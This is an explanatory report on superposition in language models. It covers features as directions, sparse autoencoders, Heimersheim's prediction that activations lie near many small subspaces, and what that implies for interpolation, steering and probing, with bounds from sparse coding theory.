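# Spiky activation space in language models: what superposition predicts about where activations lie

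## Activations, features and superposition

Activation space is the set of all internal states that a language model could have at one point in its computation. Each state is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and each number corresponds to one dimension of the space. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, want to know which parts of this space a model uses. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model represents far more properties of text than it has dimensions, but only a few of those properties are present at any moment. If this is right, the model's states should lie near a large collection of low-dimensional subspaces, leaving most of the space empty.

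### The residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Most current models are transformers, networks that pass the text through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between tokens. They alternate with MLP layers, which process each token separately using thousands of neurons, units that each apply a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of their inputs.

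For each token, the model starts with a vector of d numbers called the token's embedding. Each layer computes an update from the current vector and adds it to that vector. The result is a running sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. In the rest of this report, an activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer for one token. It is a point in a d-dimensional space, where d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

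The residual stream has no privileged basis. If the whole space is rotated, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it is rotated to match, the model behaves identically. Individual coordinates therefore have no special meaning, and any structure has to lie in directions. The stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons per dimension have written to it.

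### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give the example of a headline reporting that Djokovic has overwhelmed Nadal for the Wimbledon title. A good representation of it should make several things available: that the text is about tennis, that it names these two players, that the event took place in England, that the victory was decisive. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each such feature has its own fixed direction in activation space, and the activation is the sum of each active feature's strength times its direction:

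a = z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + zₙfₙ

Here a is the activation, fᵢ is the direction of feature i (a vector of length 1), and zᵢ is the strength of feature i on this input, which is zero when the feature is absent. The directions are the same for every text, but the strengths can depend on the text in very complicated ways. For example, working out whether a victory was decisive takes many layers of computation. The hypothesis requires only the last step, from strengths to activation, to be linear.

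We might expect models to represent features this way because a neuron begins by taking a weighted sum, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature that lies along a direction in a single step. But a weighted sum cannot always read back a feature stored along a direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) therefore distinguishes linear representation, which is the formula above, from linear accessibility. Linear accessibility means that each feature has a probe vector whose dot product with the activation gives that feature's strength to within a small error. The probe vector need not equal the feature's own direction. For example, if the directions for "cat" and "happy" are 60° apart, a "cat" probe at right angles to "happy" still reads "cat" perfectly. Probes can read every feature perfectly only if the directions are linearly independent,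 and more than d directions in d dimensions never are.

### Fitting more features than dimensions

A d-dimensional space has at most d mutually orthogonal directions. In superposition, a model represents n > d features along directions that are nearly orthogonal. This causes interference, in which an active feature produces a false signal along the directions of other features.

The smallest interesting case fits on a sheet of paper. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, takes five features in two dimensions, with directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and have a dot product of cos 72° ≈ 0.31. Directions two corners apart meet at 144°, with a dot product of about −0.81. Suppose features 1 and 2 are both on at strength 1, so that the activation is f₁ + f₂. Reading feature 1 means taking the dot product with f₁:

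f₁·(f₁ + f₂) = 1 + 0.31 = 1.31

The true strength is 1, and the extra 0.31 is interference from feature 2. The same calculation for the three features that are off gives −0.50, −1.62 and −0.50. These errors are large, but a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, removes all three.

If features 1 and 3 are active instead, the readout gives only 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for feature 2, which is off. No better readout could fix this, because f₁ + f₃ is the same point as 0.62 times f₂. The pentagon works as a code only if such pairs rarely occur together, which is why sparsity matters. Sparsity is the condition that only a small number k of the n features are active on any one input.

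High-dimensional spaces can hold many more nearly orthogonal directions than they have dimensions. Levine notes that for any tolerance ε between 0 and 1, the number of directions whose dot products all stay within ±ε grows exponentially with ε²d, where d is the number of dimensions. A standard estimate based on random directions gives at least e^(ε²d/4) of them. With d = 4,096, that is about 28,000 directions for ε = 0.1, nearly seven times the number of dimensions, and about 6 × 10¹⁷ for ε = 0.2.

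Small overlaps add up, though, so whether the interference matters depends on how many features are active. If k features are active at strength 1 and their directions are random in d dimensions, the typical interference on any other feature is about √(k/d). For k = 100 and d = 4,096, this is 0.16, a tolerable error against a true signal of 1. If 100,000 features were active at once, it would be about 4.9, and no single feature could be read.

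Those are typical values. Garg and colleagues asked how many dimensions guarantee an accurate reading of every feature for every combination of k active features. They prove that a number proportional to k² log n is enough for linear readings, and that far fewer would not be. For a fixed k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with d, but doubling the number of simultaneously active features requires roughly four times the dimensions. Nonlinear decoding methods need only about k log(n/k). Garg and colleagues also show that adding an offset and a nonlinear function to a linear probe does not significantly raise the number of features a layer can store, so a single neuron cannot achieve most of that reduction.

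### The toy models of 2022

Room for a packing does not mean that training will find it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that it can, in networks small enough to inspect completely. They had no list of true features for a real model, so they invented data in which the features were known. Each input x is a list of n strengths. Every entry is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix W squeezes the n numbers into d, and the network then tries to rebuild the original list:

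x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions. Multiplying the compressed vector by Wᵀ gives its dot product with each direction, and b is a list of adjustable offsets. Training minimises the squared error between x and x′, with each feature's error weighted by its importance.

The team varied the features' sparsity, importance and correlations in networks ranging from two features in one dimension to 400 features in 30. They also trained a linear version without the ReLU, which never used superposition. It gave the d most important features a dimension each and dropped the rest. The ReLU network did the same when features were dense, but began using superposition as they became sparse. With five features in two dimensions, it represented only two on dense data, at right angles. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite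 directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

The ReLU matters because it removes negative interference whenever only one feature is active. Removing positive interference also requires the offsets. In the pentagon, if each direction is lengthened from 1 to 1.20 and every offset is set to −0.45, a lone feature of strength 1 produces an output of exactly 1, and the other four outputs are 0. However, this adjustment understates weaker features: a lone feature of strength 0.5 produces an output of only 0.28. The trained networks learned a milder form of the same adjustment.

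When all features were equally important and equally sparse, their directions formed small groups at right angles to one another, and the directions within each group pointed to the corners of a regular shape. Elhage and colleagues found opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra, pentagons and square antiprisms (two squares, one above the other, with a twist between them). A feature in an opposite pair has half a dimension to itself, one in a triangle has two thirds, and one in a pentagon has two fifths. As sparsity increased, the networks tended to stay at such fractions. Many of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem in physics, which is to find the arrangement of electric charges on a sphere that minimises their energy. Correlations between features changed the pattern. Features that always occurred together took orthogonal directions where there was space, and features that never occurred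 together took opposite ones.

These experiments showed that superposition happens in small networks trained on data made to be sparse. They did not show how much of it occurs in language models. The team wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", with the geometric results among the least certain to carry over. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the same hypothesis, objects that the toy network's loss penalizes any positive interference, however small, whereas real networks presumably learn to ignore small amounts.

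Elhage and colleagues' main evidence from real networks was polysemanticity, the tendency of single neurons to respond to several unrelated things. Superposition would produce it, but so would other causes. For example, a network could store fewer features than it has neurons but fail to line them up with individual neurons. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread the early examples altogether. According to the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in the old model GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. The article also reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind worries that understanding part of what a neuron does will not guarantee a complete picture.

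That dispute is about neurons, not the residual stream. Even if every neuron had a single clear meaning, each would still write its output along its own direction in the stream. By the middle of a 50-layer model, there are about 100 neurons per dimension of the stream, so those directions could not all be orthogonal. Neurons with single meanings would therefore remove one argument for superposition, but there would still be reason to expect it in the stream.

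### Sparse autoencoders

In a toy model the feature directions are the columns of W, but for a language model researchers have to infer them from recorded activations. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions. Given an activation, the SAE computes a strength for every dictionary entry using a weighted sum, an offset and a ReLU, so that many strengths are exactly zero. It then multiplies each entry's direction by its strength and adds the results to reconstruct the activation. Dictionaries vary widely in size. Peng and colleagues trained some SAEs with 512 entries and others with 131,072.

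Training has two aims. The reconstruction should be close to the original activation, and it should use few entries. In the standard version the quantity to minimise is

‖a − â‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

where â is the reconstruction, m is the size of the dictionary, the z's are the strengths and λ is a number that the researcher chooses. The aims conflict, since using more entries nearly always allows a closer match, and λ sets the exchange rate between them.

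L0 is the number of entries with non-zero strength on one activation, usually averaged over many activations. Researchers often use it to estimate k, the number of features active at once, but this estimate is somewhat suspect because L0 partly depends on a setting the researcher picks. A larger λ produces a smaller L0 from the same activations, and some kinds of SAE fix L0 in advance.

Levine raises a similar worry about the dictionary itself, asking whether an SAE recovers features that the network uses or merely imposes a coordinate system that makes activations easier to describe. Mathematicians have proved that a dictionary of this kind is essentially unique when the strengths are exactly sparse and the combinations of active entries are varied enough. But features in language tend to occur together, which violates the second condition. There are also other candidate decompositions.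 Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE entries.

### Linearity, sparsity and completeness

Discussions of superposition often combine assumptions that could fail separately. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (2023) distinguishes two of them, linearity and sparsity. Linearity means each feature contributes a multiple of a fixed direction. Sparsity means only a few features are active on any input. A model could satisfy linearity with thousands of features active at once, and its activations could then fill the whole space. It could also have few active features and violate linearity, for instance if a feature's contribution changed direction as it grew stronger. Successful probing or steering along a direction is evidence that some features are linear, but not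 of how many are active at once.

The remaining assumption, completeness, is that activations consist of nothing but features. It is easy to miss because the formula for a has no term for anything else. The postulate of Peng and colleagues includes it openly, by requiring the sparse sum to equal the representation exactly for every input. A weaker and perhaps more realistic statement would be

a = z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + zₙfₙ + r

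with a remainder r that need not be sparse or have any simple description. There may also be order in how the directions themselves are arranged, which a bare list of features leaves out: Engels, Michaud and colleagues found the days of the week lying in sequence on a circle. When an SAE fails to rebuild part of an activation, the missing part could be rare features that its dictionary lacks, or it could be r. The difference matters for the shape of activation space, because a large, dense remainder would push activations away from the small subspaces even if every feature were linear and only a handful were ever on.

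## The prediction: activations lie near many small subspaces

### Heimersheim's note

Linearity, sparsity and completeness together restrict where activations can lie. Interpretability researcher Stefan Heimersheim described this restriction in a short 2025 note that begins "LLM activation space is spiky". If only a few features are active, the activation lies in the subspace spanned by their directions. Heimersheim calls such subspaces allowed and the rest of the space disallowed. A point in the disallowed space is still a sum of features, but the sum needs far more of them than a model normally has active.

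In symbols, for every activation a there is a set K of at most k features such that

a ≈ Σ zᵢfᵢ, summing only over the features i in K

K changes from token to token. For any one K, the possible sums form a subspace of at most k dimensions, and the allowed region is the union of all these subspaces. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) start from the same condition but also require the strengths to be zero or positive. They expect k to be much smaller than d, d much smaller than n, and n much smaller than the number of possible sets K. For example, there are about 10³⁴² ways to choose 100 features out of 100,000.

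Heimersheim wrote that this was "not a novel idea", though he believed many interpretability researchers were unaware of it. He credited Dmitry Vaintrob, who works on the theory of computation with superposed features, with making it clear to him. His picture of the idea was inspired by a similar plot that Dmitrii Krasheninnikov had shown him for categorical features, which take one of several values. In *Steering Clear*, Krasheninnikov and Krueger (2024) had studied steering in a toy classifier with categorical attributes, but without superposition.

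In 2023, *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* pointed out that, given linearity and sparsity, splitting activations into features is an instance of sparse coding, a problem already established in signal processing. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that the same principle underlies JPEG image compression. Heimersheim worked out what the geometry implies for experiments that interpretability researchers were already running.

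### Eight features in three dimensions

Heimersheim illustrated the idea with a toy model, based on the one by Elhage and colleagues, that has eight features in a three-dimensional activation space. He plotted the allowed points for k = 1, 2 and 3.

With k = 1, every activation is a multiple of a single feature's direction, so activations can lie only on eight lines through the origin. With k = 2, there are 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs of features, and each pair spans a plane. Each feature's line lies in seven of these planes, but most points in the space lie on none of the 28. With k = 3, there are 56 triples, but any three independent directions span the whole three-dimensional space, so activations are no longer restricted to part of it.

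These counts assume that no three of the directions lie in one plane. This holds for the corners of a square antiprism, one of the shapes that Elhage's team found in trained networks. The team also found features in opposite pairs, which violate the assumption. Eight features in four opposite pairs would give only four lines and six planes.

The allowed region shrinks further if strengths cannot be negative, as in the toy models and in sparse autoencoders. Each line becomes a ray from the origin, each plane becomes a flat wedge between two rays, and each three-dimensional subspace becomes a solid cone with three flat sides. When k = 1, the region looks like a set of spikes.

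The geometry can be easier to picture if we project the activations onto a sphere around the origin. This discards their lengths, which matters little because most transformer layers rescale the activation to a standard length before using it.

| Features active | Strengths of either sign | On the sphere | No negative strengths | On the sphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 lines | 16 points | 8 rays | 8 points |
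| 2 | 28 planes | 28 great circles | 28 sectors | 28 arcs |
| 3 | the whole space | the whole sphere | 56 cones | 56 triangles |

For k = 3 the triangles still cover the whole sphere, as long as the eight directions surround the origin. But the triangles overlap. If the directions are random, a point lies inside seven of the 56 triangles on average, so you can no longer tell from its position which features produced it.

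Features can still be readable when activations fill the space. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an example with three colours in a plane, where red, green and blue point in directions 120° apart. If all three can be present at once, a dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) lands on the same point as a salmon with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3). Allowing at most two colours at a time, with no negative strengths, removes the ambiguity. The three sectors between pairs of colour directions then cover the plane without overlapping, so each point corresponds to exactly one combination of strengths. However, the code can no longer represent salmon or white. Sparsity here restricts which inputs the model can represent, but it leaves no part of activation space unused. Part of the space is unused only when k is smaller than d.

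Heimersheim likes the picture with planes best of his three, because he expects real models to have k well above 1 and well below d. Even this picture understates how small the subspaces are relative to the full space. A plane in three dimensions leaves out one dimension, while a 100-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space leaves out 3,996.

Three dimensions are also a poor setting for superposition. By the Welch–Rankin bound, any set of n unit vectors in d dimensions includes a pair whose dot product has an absolute value of at least √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))). For eight directions in three dimensions that is 0.49, which is a lot of interference. For 100,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions it is 0.015. Heimersheim raised a related objection in 2026 to experiments that looked for superposition in layers cut down to ten neurons. He wrote that superposition only really works in high dimensions,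 so its absence from such a small layer is little evidence about a full-sized model. The drawing shows what a union of subspaces looks like, but it is not evidence that models have one.

### A softer limit

In real models, the number of active features k will vary from token to token. Heimersheim suggests something like 100 ± 20 active features and describes the allowed region as a union of subspaces with roughly 80 to 120 dimensions.

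The lower limit of that range matters only if an active feature must have some minimum strength. Otherwise, a sum of 80 features is also a sum of 120 features in which 40 have strength zero. Every 80-dimensional subspace then lies inside many 120-dimensional ones, so the allowed region is the union of the 120-dimensional subspaces. If there is a minimum strength, a point with 30 active features is also unusual, although in a different way from a point with 300.

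The limit of 120 active features is approximate. If we read ±20 as one standard deviation of a bell curve, about 16% of real activations have more than 120 active features, and about 2% have more than 140. An activation with 200, five standard deviations above the mean, almost never occurs. The region's edge is therefore gradual, but it spans only a few dozen features in a space with thousands of dimensions, so Heimersheim's qualitative conclusions still hold.

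Some features may not be sparse. Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) noted that some directions in GPT-2 small encode a token's position in the text and are not sparse. Such directions would belong to every allowed subspace. A handful of them would add only a few dimensions to each subspace, but thousands would make the subspaces too large for the prediction to hold.

### Moving from one activation towards another

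Heimersheim's central inference is that interpolating between two activations, or moving along the straight line from one to the other, should take a model out of distribution fairly quickly, to activations unlike any that occur when it processes ordinary text.

Counting features gives a quick version of the argument. Suppose activations A and B each have 100 active features, s of which they share. Unless some strengths cancel, every feature active in A or B is also active at their midpoint, so the midpoint has 200 − s active features. That number is at most 120 only if s is at least 80. With 100,000 equally common, independent features, the expected overlap would be 0.1. Real overlaps must be larger, since some features are much more common than others, and two tokens from one document probably share features for its language and subject. But an overlap of 80 would still be surprising for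 unrelated texts.

Counting active features is flawed because the count jumps to 200 − s as soon as the point leaves A, even if the point has moved only a thousandth of the way and the added features are negligibly weak. We also need a measure of distance.

Take the simplest case, in which A and B have equal length L and no features in common, and B is orthogonal to every direction active in A. A fraction a of the way from A to B, the point is

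x = (1 − a)A + aB

The part (1 − a)A lies in A's subspace, and the part aB is orthogonal to it. The distance from x to that subspace is therefore aL. By Pythagoras, the squared length of x is L²((1 − a)² + a²). Dividing the squared distance by the squared length gives the share of x that A's features cannot account for:

a² / (a² + (1 − a)²)

This is about 1% at a = 0.1, 10% at a = 0.25, 20% at a = 1/3 and 50% at the midpoint. Beyond the midpoint, B's subspace is closer, and the same numbers apply in reverse. "Relatively quickly" therefore describes the middle of the path fairly well but not its beginning, because the error grows with the square of a.

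Real activations will not meet the conditions exactly. B will have a small component inside A's subspace. If B points in a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, about 100/4,096 (2.4%) of its squared length falls inside a given 100-dimensional subspace. This lowers the midpoint error from 50% to about 49%.

Shared features have a larger effect. If half of each activation's squared length comes from features that both activations have at the same strength, and the rest is orthogonal as before, the midpoint error drops to 17%. A constant vector present in every activation has the same effect. GPT-2's activations have a non-zero average, and Heimersheim and Mendel did not subtract it. Measuring relative error without first subtracting the average therefore makes interpolation look more harmless than it is.

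A further complication weakens the prediction more than either of these. The allowed subspace nearest to the midpoint could mix the strongest features of A and B. Suppose again that A and B share nothing and that all 200 directions are orthogonal, and that we keep only 100 of them, the strongest 50 from each side. If all strengths are equal, half of the squared length is still missing. If strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the data that Elhage's team used, the missing share is only 12.5%. If they follow an exponential distribution, with many weak features and a few strong ones, the missing share is about 3%, so the midpoint would count as normal under a test that allowed 10% error.

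But unequal strengths make real activations easier to approximate too. With exponential strengths, 50 features capture about 97% of A. The midpoint contains two such sets at half strength, so it needs 100 features to reach 97%. The same doubling occurs at any other level of accuracy, so the prediction is better stated as a ratio than as a fixed percentage. For two unrelated activations with similar patterns of strengths, the midpoint should need about twice as many features as either endpoint for the same relative error.

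### Which moves stay allowed

Although the straight line from A to B leaves the allowed region, a path that swaps features one at a time stays inside it. One of A's features fades out while one of B's fades in, then the same happens with the next pair, so no more than 101 features are ever active. The allowed region is therefore connected.

An activation stays in its own subspace when we rescale it or change the strengths of features that are already active. This is the safest kind of change, but it covers only 100 of the 4,096 dimensions in our example, and a feature can be turned down only to zero because strengths cannot be negative.

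Adding a single inactive feature is nearly as safe. The point leaves its old subspace, possibly by a large distance, but enters a neighbouring one with 101 active features, which is well within the soft limit. Heimersheim's exemptions from his warning are not quite consistent. He exempts interpolation when its direction exactly matches a feature, whether or not that feature is active, but he exempts steering only when its direction is a combination of active features. The geometry supports the broader exemption, at least for one inactive feature or a few.

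Adding many inactive features at once moves the point outside the region. A random direction is the extreme case, because it generally takes d features to write one exactly as a sum. The difference B − A between two real activations is a milder case, which Heimersheim and Mendel estimate consists of a couple hundred features, about half of them negative. Adding a fraction of B − A to A weakens A's features without making them negative. Adding it to a third activation gives negative strengths to any of A's features that the third activation lacks, which also moves the point outside the region if negative strengths have no meaning for the model.

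These conditions restrict only the number of active features and their signs, so a point can satisfy both and still be unlike the activations that real text produces. For example, adding a tennis feature to the activation at a token in the middle of a sorting algorithm keeps the number of features acceptable, but hardly any text produces that combination. The true distribution of activations is therefore narrower than the allowed region, and points inside the region can be out of distribution, as all points outside it are.

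### Three predictions

Heimersheim drew three consequences, about perturbing activations, steering with them and probing them. He states them informally, and each has a qualification that could explain away a contrary result, so we need to specify what would count against them.

Midpoints between activations from unrelated texts should take about twice as many features to reconstruct as the activations themselves, at the same relative error. If they take no more, then either activations do not lie near small subspaces or the dictionary used for the test is too poor to show it.

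Heimersheim concluded that his perturbation experiments had probably pushed models severely out of distribution, which made the results more confusing. In the 2024 experiments, GPT-2's output barely changed until a random perturbation had turned the activation by about 40°. At that angle, a perturbation orthogonal to the active features would put about 41% of the activation's squared length (sin² 40°) outside the original subspace.

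He left room for "some error correction", which could explain any result unless it comes with further conditions. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) supplies one. Storing many features in few dimensions does not by itself require error correction, but computing with them does, because interference would otherwise build up from layer to layer. The network has to suppress that noise without suppressing real features, so it should be more sensitive to changes along feature directions than along other directions. A push along one feature should therefore alter the output sooner than a push along a mixture of features. If equally long pushes have the same effect, error correction of this kind cannot explain why models tolerate disallowed points. Finding the predicted difference would be less conclusive, since Ferreira da Silva and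 Heimersheim concede that a model might instead be pulling activations back onto a smooth lower-dimensional surface.

Steering a model by adding a vector to an activation should move the activation far out of distribution, unless the vector is aligned with active features or, on the more generous reading, with very few inactive ones. How far depends on the vector's length. If the vector is r times as long as the activation and orthogonal to its active features, those features cannot account for r²/(1 + r²) of the steered activation's squared length. That share is 10% for a vector one third as long as the activation and 50% for one of equal length.

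A fair test would compare vectors of the same length. Vectors that combine many inactive features should damage unrelated behaviour, such as fluency, more than vectors along a single feature or a combination of active ones. The prediction fails if the damage depends only on length. It also fails if long vectors with many inactive features routinely change only the intended behaviour, unless there is evidence that error correction removes the excess.

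A linear probe aligned with one sparse feature should pick up only interference on most tokens, and give a substantial score only on the few where the feature is active. At the interference level of 0.16 from the earlier example, interference alone would push the score above 0.5 on fewer than one token in a thousand. A histogram of scores should therefore show a narrow peak around zero containing nearly all tokens, with a small separate group or a thin tail to one side. A broad, smooth spread of scores for a feature known to be rare would contradict this prediction.

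Heimersheim reported that probes typically give non-negligible scores on most tokens. He suggested two possible explanations. The property might be present throughout the texts, as deception could be in a test about deception, though he cited scores on random samples from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, as a reason to doubt this. Or the probe might be reading several features at once. Even rare features could then produce scores on most tokens. If a probe mixes 100 independent features that are each active on 1% of tokens, at least one of them will be active on 63% of tokens.

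## Theory: how much of the space is allowed, and when a point reveals its features

Superposition predicts that activations lie near many small subspaces, but finding them there would mean little if nearly every point in the space were close to one. The share of the space close to these subspaces depends on the number of dimensions, the number of features, the number active at once and the error we accept. For realistic values, it ranges from almost nothing to possibly everything.

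### Unions of subspaces

Unions of subspaces are a standard model in signal processing. Older sampling theory assumed that a signal lies in one known subspace, such as the set of sounds with no frequency above some limit. Aldroubi, Cabrelli and Molter (2007), in *Optimal Non-Linear Models for Sparsity and Sampling*, credit Lu and Do with the more general assumption that the signal lies in one of many subspaces.

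Eldar and Mishali (2008), in *Robust Recovery of Signals From a Structured Union of Subspaces*, point out that a union of subspaces is not itself a subspace. For example, two points on different lines through the origin usually add up to a point on neither line. If each subspace is spanned by k of n directions, there are C(n,k) subspaces, one for each way to choose the k directions. Eldar and Mishali also let each of the n directions be replaced by a small subspace. A circular feature such as the day of the week would need a plane, so 100 such features active at once would span 200 dimensions.

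The number of subspaces matters because any finite set of activations lies on a union of lines if each activation can have its own line. Aldroubi and colleagues therefore describe the sparsity of a data set with three numbers: the number of subspaces, the maximum dimension of each, and the total distance of the data from them. Superposition allows an enormous number of subspaces, about 10²⁷² with 20,000 directions and k = 100, but a fairly small dictionary determines them all.

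We also have to include the error, because without it the allowed region has zero volume whenever k is smaller than d, however many features there are. In the same way, any finite number of planes has zero volume in three-dimensional space. "Most of activation space goes unused" would then be true of every such model, and so uninformative. *Denoising by Sparse Approximation* (Fletcher, Rangan and colleagues, 2006) illustrates the problem with lines in a plane. Three lines and a hundred lines both have zero area, but three leave wide gaps, while a hundred pass close to almost every point.

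### The distance from a random point to the region

Let the tolerance t be the largest share of a point's squared length that its best approximation by k features may leave out. Rescaling a point doesn't change this share, so we can work on the unit sphere and ask what fraction of the sphere lies within tolerance t of the allowed region.

We can get a random direction by drawing d independent numbers from a standard normal distribution and using them as coordinates. We choose the axes so that the first k span a given k-dimensional subspace. Let X be the sum of the squares of the first k coordinates and Y the sum of the squares of the other d − k. The subspace misses a share Y/(X + Y) of the squared length. This share follows a beta distribution with parameters (d − k)/2 and k/2, a standard fact that Fletcher and colleagues also use, and its mean is 1 − k/d.

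For d = 768 and k = 100, a subspace misses 87% of a random point's squared length on average, with a standard deviation of only 1.7 percentage points. The chance that it misses 10% or less is about 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷⁴. But there are 10²⁷² subspaces to try. Adding up their chances gives

fraction of the sphere within tolerance t ≤ C(n,k) · P[Beta((d − k)/2, k/2) ≤ t]

The right-hand side is only an upper bound because it counts a point several times if the point is close to several subspaces. If every k directions are linearly independent, the bound also equals the average number of subspaces within tolerance of a random point. If the bound is 0.01, at least 99% of the sphere is not close to any allowed subspace. A bound above 1 doesn't prove that the region covers the whole sphere. If the bound is 1,000, a random point is close to 1,000 subspaces on average, but those subspaces could all cluster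 around a small part of the sphere.

### Three sizes of model

The first two cases below use 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 small. The third uses 2,304, the width of Gemma 2 2B. The feature counts are typical of sparse autoencoder dictionaries.

| d | n | k | Number of subspaces | Bound at t = 10% | Tolerance at which the bound reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 20,000 | 100 | 10²⁷² | 0.015 | about 10% |
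| 768 | 20,000 | 30 | 4 × 10⁹⁶ | 10⁻²⁴⁸ | about 48% |
| 2,304 | 16,384 | 100 | 2 × 10²⁶³ | 10⁻⁷⁵⁴ | about 50% |

With 100 active features in GPT-2 small, the bound excludes 98.5% of the sphere at a tolerance of 10%, but nothing at 11%. With 30 active features, or with 100 in a model three times as wide, the bound at 10% excludes all but an extremely small fraction of the sphere. So the claim that activations are within 10% of a combination of 100 features could be nearly uninformative for GPT-2 small but extremely strong for the wider model.

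The bound falls sharply as the tolerance tightens. In the first case, going from 10% to 9.5% lowers it from 0.015 to less than one in a billion, and at 5% it is about 10⁻¹⁰¹. A claim about the allowed region of a small model therefore needs a precisely stated tolerance.

Requiring feature strengths to be zero or positive shrinks each subspace to a cone, which for random directions fills on average 1/2ᵏ of the subspace. With k = 100, this divides the bound by about 10³⁰, but the tolerance at which the bound reaches 1 rises only from 10% to about 12.5%.

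Restrictions on which features occur together could tighten the bound much more. The bound counts every combination of 100 features, even those that make no sense together. If only 10⁵⁰ of the 10²⁷² combinations could occur, the bound for the first case would reach 1 at about 51% instead of 10%. Nobody knows the true number, but the table probably understates how much of the space real text leaves unused.

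A constant vector in all activations has the opposite effect. If it makes up half of their squared length, an error of 10% of the total squared length is an error of 20% of the part that varies. This would be well past the point where the bound stops excluding anything in the first case, but would make no practical difference in the other two.

### Does the region fill the sphere?

Fletcher and colleagues bounded the same quantity by a different route. They proved that for any set of n directions, however cleverly arranged, the best approximation by k of them misses on average at least this share of a random point's squared length:

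C(n,k)^(−2/(d−k)) · (k/d)^(k/(d−k)) · (1 − k/d)

The proof treats sparse approximation as a way of compressing data. Specifying the subspace takes at most log₂ C(n,k) bits, about 904 in the first case, and recording a position inside it takes more. Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory limits how accurately a given number of bits can describe random Gaussian data. If sparse approximation were too accurate, the combined description would be more accurate than that limit allows.

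For the three cases, the formula gives minimum average errors of 9.8%, 46% and 48%, close to the tolerances in the table. For the running example of 100 active features out of 100,000 in 4,096 dimensions, it gives 60%. The number of active features matters most. In the first case, doubling it to 200 lowers the minimum error from 9.8% to 0.9%, whereas doubling the total number of features to 40,000 lowers it only to 8.0%.

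This theorem supports the volume bound, but it doesn't show that the region fills the sphere once the bound passes 1. That requires a guarantee that good approximations exist. Jeong and Kim (2009), in *Sparse Linear Representation*, proved that every point on the sphere has a good sparse approximation if the dictionary's size grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. They start with a dictionary in which every point has a reasonably close direction. They approximate the point with that direction, approximate what remains with another direction from the same dictionary, and repeat. Each step multiplies the squared error by the same factor, so after k steps the squared error is about n^(−2k/d) even for the worst point.

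Language models are unlikely to be in that regime. With the numbers from the first case, Jeong and Kim's formula gives an error of 7.6%, but Fletcher and colleagues proved that no dictionary of that size can have an average error below 9.8%.

Sparse regression codes, which are used for data compression, come closer to realistic dictionary sizes. *The Rate-Distortion Function and Excess-Distortion Exponent of Sparse Regression Codes* (2014) describes them as using a dictionary of random directions divided into equal sections. Each codeword is a sum of one direction from every section, all with the same fixed strength. The dictionary needs to grow only as a power of the dimension. *Lossy Compression via Sparse Linear Regression* (2012) shows that these codes reach Shannon's limit as the dimension grows, for squared errors below about 20%.

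For a rough estimate, we can divide the 20,000 directions of the first case into 100 sections of 200. Taking one direction from each section gives 200¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10²³⁰ codewords. At Shannon's limit, that many codewords would approximate a random point with an error of about 25%. The allowed region contains all of these codewords and many more points, since it lets us choose the strengths freely and take several directions from one section. So if the 20,000 directions are random, the typical error for a random point is probably between 10% and 25%. A tolerance of 25% would therefore exclude very little of the space in this small model.

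Fletcher and colleagues note that deciding whether a k-term approximation of a given accuracy exists is NP-complete, so a fast general method for finding one is unlikely. A simple one-step method takes the 100 directions with the largest dot products with the point, then fits the best strengths for them. If the directions are random, this misses about 40% of a random point's squared length.

A sparse autoencoder also picks its entries in one step, so it would reconstruct random points poorly. If it reconstructs real activations much more accurately than it would random points, using 100 entries, that is evidence that the activations are unusual, even where the volume bound excludes nothing.

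### When a point determines its features

Even if the region is small, different sets of features may produce the same point in it. In the pentagon code, for example, the sum of features 1 and 3 is the same point as feature 2 at strength 0.62.

An exact sum of at most k features comes from only one such set of features if every 2k feature directions are linearly independent. If two different sets produced the same point, subtracting one sum from the other would give a nontrivial combination of at most 2k directions that equals zero, which linear independence rules out. Random directions meet this condition whenever 2k is at most d. In the first case, 2k is 200 and d is 768, so every exact sum of 100 features comes from only one set.

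The three-colour code from the previous section shows that this condition is sufficient but not necessary. Two active colours in a plane give 2k = 4 and d = 2, yet each point has a unique explanation. The explanations are unique only because strengths can't be negative. If they could be, any two colours could produce every point in the plane.

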